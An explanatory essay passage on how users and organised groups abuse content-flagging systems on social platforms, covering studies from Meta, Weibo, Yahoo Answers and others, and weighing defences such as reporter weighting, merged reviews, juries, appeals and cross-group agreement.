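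Mass reporting can also silence political critics. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes a network in Vietnam whose members filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against activists and other government critics, trying to get them removed from Facebook. The network mostly used real and duplicate accounts, so a check for fake identities would have missed many of them. In 2022 Meta removed about 2,800 accounts, groups and pages in Indonesia that had falsely accused people of offences such as terrorism and bullying, according to a company statement quoted by Social Media Today.

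These are Meta's descriptions of networks it caught, and they don't include how many targets lost posts or accounts. It is also hard to tell whether the problem is growing. Meta's *Security* page counts more than 200 takedowns since 2017, but doesn't separate mass reporting from covert influence operations, espionage and harassment. Mass reporting is not one of the five threat areas in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026).

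Some officials abuse flags themselves. For *How Do Toothless Tigers Bite?*, Zhang, Xu and Liu (2024) spent three months in 2022 at a county internet office in eastern China, where seven formal employees were supposed to monitor more than 60 platforms. The office lacked the technology, staff and power to censor everything its superiors wanted gone, so it organised mass reporting of critical posts. These reports looked to the platform like complaints from ordinary users.

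Coordination doesn't prove abuse, however. *Cleaning Up the Streets* cites a study of Taylor Swift fans who reported fake pornographic images of her on X. Like the fans on Weibo, they acted together to protect a celebrity, but their complaint was well founded. A system that relied only on data about who reported what, and when, could easily confuse the two groups.

### Users who exaggerate

People who flag strategically for their own benefit are much more common, and usually harmless. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people listen to songs in two sessions on a specially built music player. Before the second session, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the system learned people's tastes. Participants told that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as participants told that it mainly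 used listening time.

To check whether participants were trying to please the researchers, Cen and colleagues promised personal recommendations to only half of them. The two halves behaved differently on almost every measure, which suggests that people were trying to improve their recommendations. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they did similar things on real platforms. Some ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones, and others kept separate accounts for different moods.

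The experiment was about music, and it told people how the system worked, while most users have to guess. Still, people have good reasons to exaggerate their objections. In the YouTube audits, a single tap on "not interested" had little effect, while 40 had a large one. X's published weights may also encourage exaggeration. In August 2026, a predicted report counted more than five times as heavily against a post as a predicted "not interested", so someone who had read the code might report a post they merely found dull.

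Suppose an app lets people mark an objection as mild or strong. Of 200 people who object to diet videos, 100 are bored with them and 100 have had eating disorders. If a mild objection seems to do nothing, all 200 will choose "strong". The platform can still act on every objection, and the bored users will lose a few videos they might have enjoyed. But it can no longer tell which users need the strictest filter, and if it uses their answers to judge how harmful the videos are, it will count twice as many strong objections as it should. Making mild objections work properly would remove much of the reason to exaggerate.

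### Groups that move a ranking

A small group can have a large effect on a recommender without making false complaints. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024), Baumann and Mendler-Dünner studied how fans could promote a little-known artist's song. They used a model, released by a large music streaming platform, that learns from users' playlists which songs tend to follow others. The fans add the song to playlists they already own, choosing its position carefully, and don't need to know how the model works.

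A group controlling only 60 playlists could get the song recommended up to 25 times as often as its frequency in the training data would suggest. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which reprints the study's abstract, reports that groups controlling less than 0.01 per cent of the training data got their song up to 40 times as many recommendations as other songs that appeared about as often. Recommendations of other songs stayed largely the same, including for the fans.

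This seems closer to campaigning than to cheating, since the playlists are real and few other artists lose much. The method would be more worrying if a few dozen people could also use it to bury a song or a post by placing their flags carefully. Nobody appears to have tested that. X's ranking model also learns from sequences of user actions, including objections, so a group could still do harm even if it supplies a tiny share of the data.

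### How common abuse is

The strongest evidence that most people flag honestly is more than ten years old. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues, 2015) analysed 10 million abuse reports from 2012 and 2013 on Yahoo Answers, a site where people answered each other's questions. Human inspectors checked reports before deleting anything. Users could report as much as they liked with no penalty for being wrong, so the reporting system would have been easy to misuse.

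Kayes and colleagues compared how many flags each person had made with how many the inspectors had upheld. The correlation was 0.80 for flags on questions and 0.92 for flags on answers, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. They concluded that a flag was very likely to be valid, but the correlations don't establish this, because they would also be perfect if inspectors upheld exactly a third of everyone's flags. Correlations this high make it unlikely that many of the people who flagged most were making mostly false flags while others made mostly valid ones.

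A few organised attacks would barely change a correlation across so many users. Yahoo Answers users also had less to fight over than users of a network where politicians and celebrities compete for attention. The inspectors' decisions were the only test of validity, so any bias they shared with the reporters would have made the flags seem more valid than they were.

The study also found that counting flags is a poor way to identify offenders. Only about half of the most-flagged 1 per cent of users had lost their accounts, partly because people who post a lot collect more flags. Subtracting the valid flags expected for how much a user posts worked better. Of the top 1 per cent ranked this way on their questions, 64 per cent had lost their accounts, compared with 52 per cent under a simple count. But around 40 per cent of all suspended users had never received a flag.

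Newer data from Weibo also suggest that coordinated reporting is rare, at least in one part of the site. Zhao and Hu (2025), in *Unveiling Strategic Governance and User Dynamics in Weibo’s Community-driven Content Moderation System*, examined 11 million public cases from 2012 to 2021. They found 928 users, in 227 clusters, who belonged to pairs that had reported the same target at least three times. Together these users made about 14,000 reports, little more than 0.1 per cent of the number of cases. Some were fans of singers, while others may simply have agreed about what was offensive.

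This doesn't refute the earlier estimate of 70 million reports in a month. An archive of 11 million cases over ten years can't contain those reports, so the two studies must be measuring largely different things. Zhao and Hu also can't confirm that the archive is complete, and their test would miss a group that attacked each target only once. Even if most flags on a platform are honest, most people under organised attack there could still receive mostly dishonest ones.

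### Counting some reporters more than others

A platform that suppresses posts automatically after a certain number of flags is easy to attack. Suppose the threshold is 30 and a post gets 5 honest flags and 50 from a coordinated group. The total is 55, so the platform suppresses the post.

The platform could instead weight each flag by the reporter's record. Suppose a flag counts as 0.8 if the reporter's past flags have proved reliable and 0.05 if the account is unproven, and the threshold is now 10. If the 5 honest flags come from proven reporters and the 50 attackers are unproven, the total is 4 + 2.5 = 6.5, and the post stays up. A post with 20 honest flags from proven reporters scores 16, so the platform catches it, although a simple count would have missed it.

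| Who flags the post | Simple count (threshold 30) | Weighted total (threshold 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 proven reporters and 50 unproven attackers | 55, suppressed | 6.5, stays up |
| 20 proven reporters | 20, stays up | 16, suppressed |
| 100 honest newcomers | 100, suppressed | 5, stays up |
| 5 proven reporters and 50 attackers, 5 of whom have built a record | 55, suppressed | 10.25, suppressed |

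The third row shows the main disadvantage for honest users. Reports from a hundred people who have never reported anything before, perhaps because nothing had upset them enough, count for less than reports from seven regulars. The first-time reporters might know the most about the harm.

The fourth row shows how attackers can respond. If the post already has 5 honest flags, a group of 50 accounts needs only 5 with a good record. If none had a good record, the group would need 120 accounts.

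How hard it is to build a record depends on the rule. Take a simple one:

weight = (reports upheld + 1) / (reports made + 20)

A new account's weight starts at 1/20, or 0.05, and reaches 0.8 after 75 upheld reports with no mistakes. Five accounts would need 375 correct reports between them, which is tedious but not difficult on a site full of obvious spam. After that, one false report lowers an account's weight only from 0.80 to 0.79, and 20 lower it only to 0.66. If the platform counted each false report as ten, 20 of them would cut the weight to 0.26, but honest people might then stop reporting anything they were unsure about.

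The platform also has to find out when a report is false. If it suppresses posts automatically and treats each suppression as proof that the reporters were right, a successful attack will improve the attackers' records.

Real attackers have found it easier to switch accounts. According to Lantern's summary of the research at the Chinese county office, platforms gave less credence to accounts that reported too much. The office responded by recruiting new accounts from visitors and borrowing others from staff on loan, and it kept the login details in a spreadsheet. This works if platforms give new accounts more weight than overused ones. Starting new accounts at a very low weight would make the method much less useful, but it would also discount flags from honest newcomers.

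A platform might instead give more weight to flags from older accounts, but people can stockpile those accounts. Meta's 2026 threat report describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts created in Pakistan, which the company thinks someone was probably storing as "pre-aged inventory". The case comes from the report's section on fraud, so it shows that people can age accounts in bulk, but not that anyone planned to use these for false reports.

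A good record doesn't guarantee good motives either. Zhao and Hu identified 22,014 frequent reporters who repeatedly targeted the same accounts, averaging at least three reports per target. Some were probably pursuing quarrels. They won 61.1 per cent of the cases Weibo judged, slightly above the average of 58.5 per cent, so weighting reports by past success would have favoured them a little. People who reported many different accounts won 73.7 per cent of their judged cases, but Weibo ignored about 70 per cent of the cases they brought, mostly complaints about spam, so they would have had trouble building a record.

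Another option is to treat accounts that repeatedly report the same targets as a single reporter. In the example, the 50 attackers would then add at most 0.8 to the total, even with perfect records. But the Taylor Swift fans would also count as one reporter, and so would volunteers who often agree because they recognise the same kind of abuse.

### Other defences and what they cost

The most reliable defence is to let a flag change only the flagger's own feed. Fifty attackers could then hide a post only from themselves. This suits personal objections but does nothing for public ones. The platform would also have to keep each person's flags out of the data it uses to predict other people's reactions. Otherwise, attackers who behaved like a target's usual audience might lead the system to predict that this audience dislikes the target. But with flags kept separate, each new user would have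 to flag things that thousands of others had already objected to.

Human review lets a platform act on a public objection without relying on the number of flags, but the platform still needs to merge duplicate reports. Suppose reviewers wrongly remove an acceptable post 1 per cent of the time. If 50 reports go to 50 reviewers who decide independently, and any one of them can remove the post, it has about a 40 per cent chance of being removed. If the platform merges the reports into one case, the chance is 1 per cent. Merging would also have greatly reduced the work created by the fan campaigns on Weibo, where 70 million reports concerned far fewer links. A moderator quoted by Zhao and Chen complained that such reports "really consume manpower".

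Weibo tried sharing this work with its users, mainly between 2012 and 2014, by sending some cases to volunteer juries. The jurors sided with the person who made the report in 84.5 per cent of their votes. Weibo's own staff sided with reporters even more often, so the jurors may have been fair. In verbal abuse cases, the accused won 2.7 per cent of the time before a jury and 0.23 per cent before staff. But the jurors lost interest. They had to give a reason for each vote, and over time more of them entered only a space or a punctuation mark. Juries offer little protection against false reports if their members stop reading the cases.

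Limiting how many reports an account can make would have hindered the network in Vietnam, whose members filed complaints in bulk. It would do little against 50 people who each report a post once. It would also restrict the volunteers who report spam across the whole site.

Appeals can correct a mistake, but only after the damage has begun. A critic who gets an account back the day after an election can no longer use it to influence the vote. On Weibo, panels of verified experts heard 25,489 appeals, mostly about spam advertisements, and reversed 1.4 per cent of the decisions, or roughly 360. The original decisions may have been mostly right, or the panels may have been reluctant to overrule them. People also can't appeal against a decision they don't know about. A platform normally tells someone that it has removed their post, but an author whose post drops in the ranking because of flags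 may think that nobody liked it.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, X's system for adding context to posts, publishes a note only if people who have tended to disagree in past ratings agree that it is helpful. A platform could likewise act on flags only when they come from people who tend to disagree. This would stop many attacks, because fans of one singer or supporters of one party could no longer suppress a post on their own. Attackers would need accounts with convincing histories on both sides, and those are harder to fake than a series of correct spam reports.

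The same rule can ignore a small minority with a good reason to object. Suppose 10,000 people see a post, half from each of two groups that usually disagree, and the platform ranks the post lower only if at least 1 per cent of each group flags it. The post contains a harmless-looking word that members of a small ethnic minority recognise as a slur. The first group includes 180 of them and the second includes 20, and half of them flag the post. About five other people in each group flag it by accident or for unrelated reasons. The second group produces far fewer than the 50 flags required, so the platform does not lower the post.

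| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Members of the minority | 180 | 20 |
| Flags from the minority | 90 | 10 |
| Other flags | 5 | 5 |
| Share who flag | 1.9% | 0.3% |

The post stays where it is, although half of the people it insults have complained. If 50 attackers from the first group flagged a different post, they would also reach 1 per cent on one side and fail on the other. The rule gives the same result in both cases because it measures how widely people share an objection, not whether the objection is right.

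A minority can also suffer when the two sides do agree. If both dislike a religious group, they may flag its ordinary posts, and the platform would treat those flags as unusually reliable evidence. Waiting for agreement also takes time. Zhao and Hu cite a study of Community Notes which found that users' corrections arrived too late to do much against misinformation.

It would be safer to require agreement only before automatically lowering a post's ranking. The platform could send one-sided complaints to a reviewer, along with any reasons people gave. Fifty attackers would then trigger only one review, and the people who recognised the slur could explain it to someone who could act on it. The reviewer would need to know enough about the minority to understand the explanation.

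### What users ask for

People who flag content want to know what happens next. Shim and Jhaver (2024), in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, asked 2,936 Americans to choose one of seven rule-breaking posts and report it in a simulated app. Each person got one of 54 versions of the reporting form, which differed in how detailed the list of reasons was and whether they showed the platform's rules, had a text box, or named a human or an automated moderator.

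The text box had the clearest effect, raising people's agreement that they could fully express their objection from 4.94 to 5.67 on a scale from 1 to 7. It also made the form feel slightly more demanding (3.86 compared with 3.66), but people were no less willing to use the form again. Showing the rules made the process seem more transparent, raising that score from 5.15 to 5.33, or to 5.44 when the form included examples. Whether the moderator was a person or a machine made no significant difference.

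The open answers were mostly about what should happen after the report:

| Request | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Tell me the outcome and explain it | 284 |
| Let me track the report | 137 |
| Explain how the review works | 131 |
| Let me choose more than one reason | 90 |
| Protect the identity of people who flag | 60 |
| Hide or suspend the post as soon as someone flags it | 46 |
| Prevent false flags | 20 |
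| Allow appeals against the decision | 12 |

These numbers cover only what participants thought to mention, so others besides the 12 who asked for appeals would want them. All the participants also acted as flaggers, and every post they could choose broke a rule. People whose own posts had disappeared after a false report would probably have given appeals and checks on false flags much higher priority. The study measured whether the process felt fair, so a form with a text box that no moderator reads could score as well as one that moderators do read.

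Some of the requests help counter the abuse of flags. A written reason gives a reviewer something to check, and dozens of identical reasons suggest a coordinated campaign. Shim and Jhaver recommend that platforms explain how they penalise people who repeatedly make false reports. Platforms can penalise these people and still protect flaggers' identities, since they can keep a record of someone's reports without showing their name to the author or the reviewer.

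If a platform hid a post from everyone as soon as someone flagged it, mass reporters could make anything disappear during the review. But people who want flagged posts hidden immediately have a reasonable complaint, because they may otherwise keep seeing a threat or a humiliating picture while they wait. A platform could hide the post at once from the person who reported it and leave it up for everyone else until a reviewer decides.
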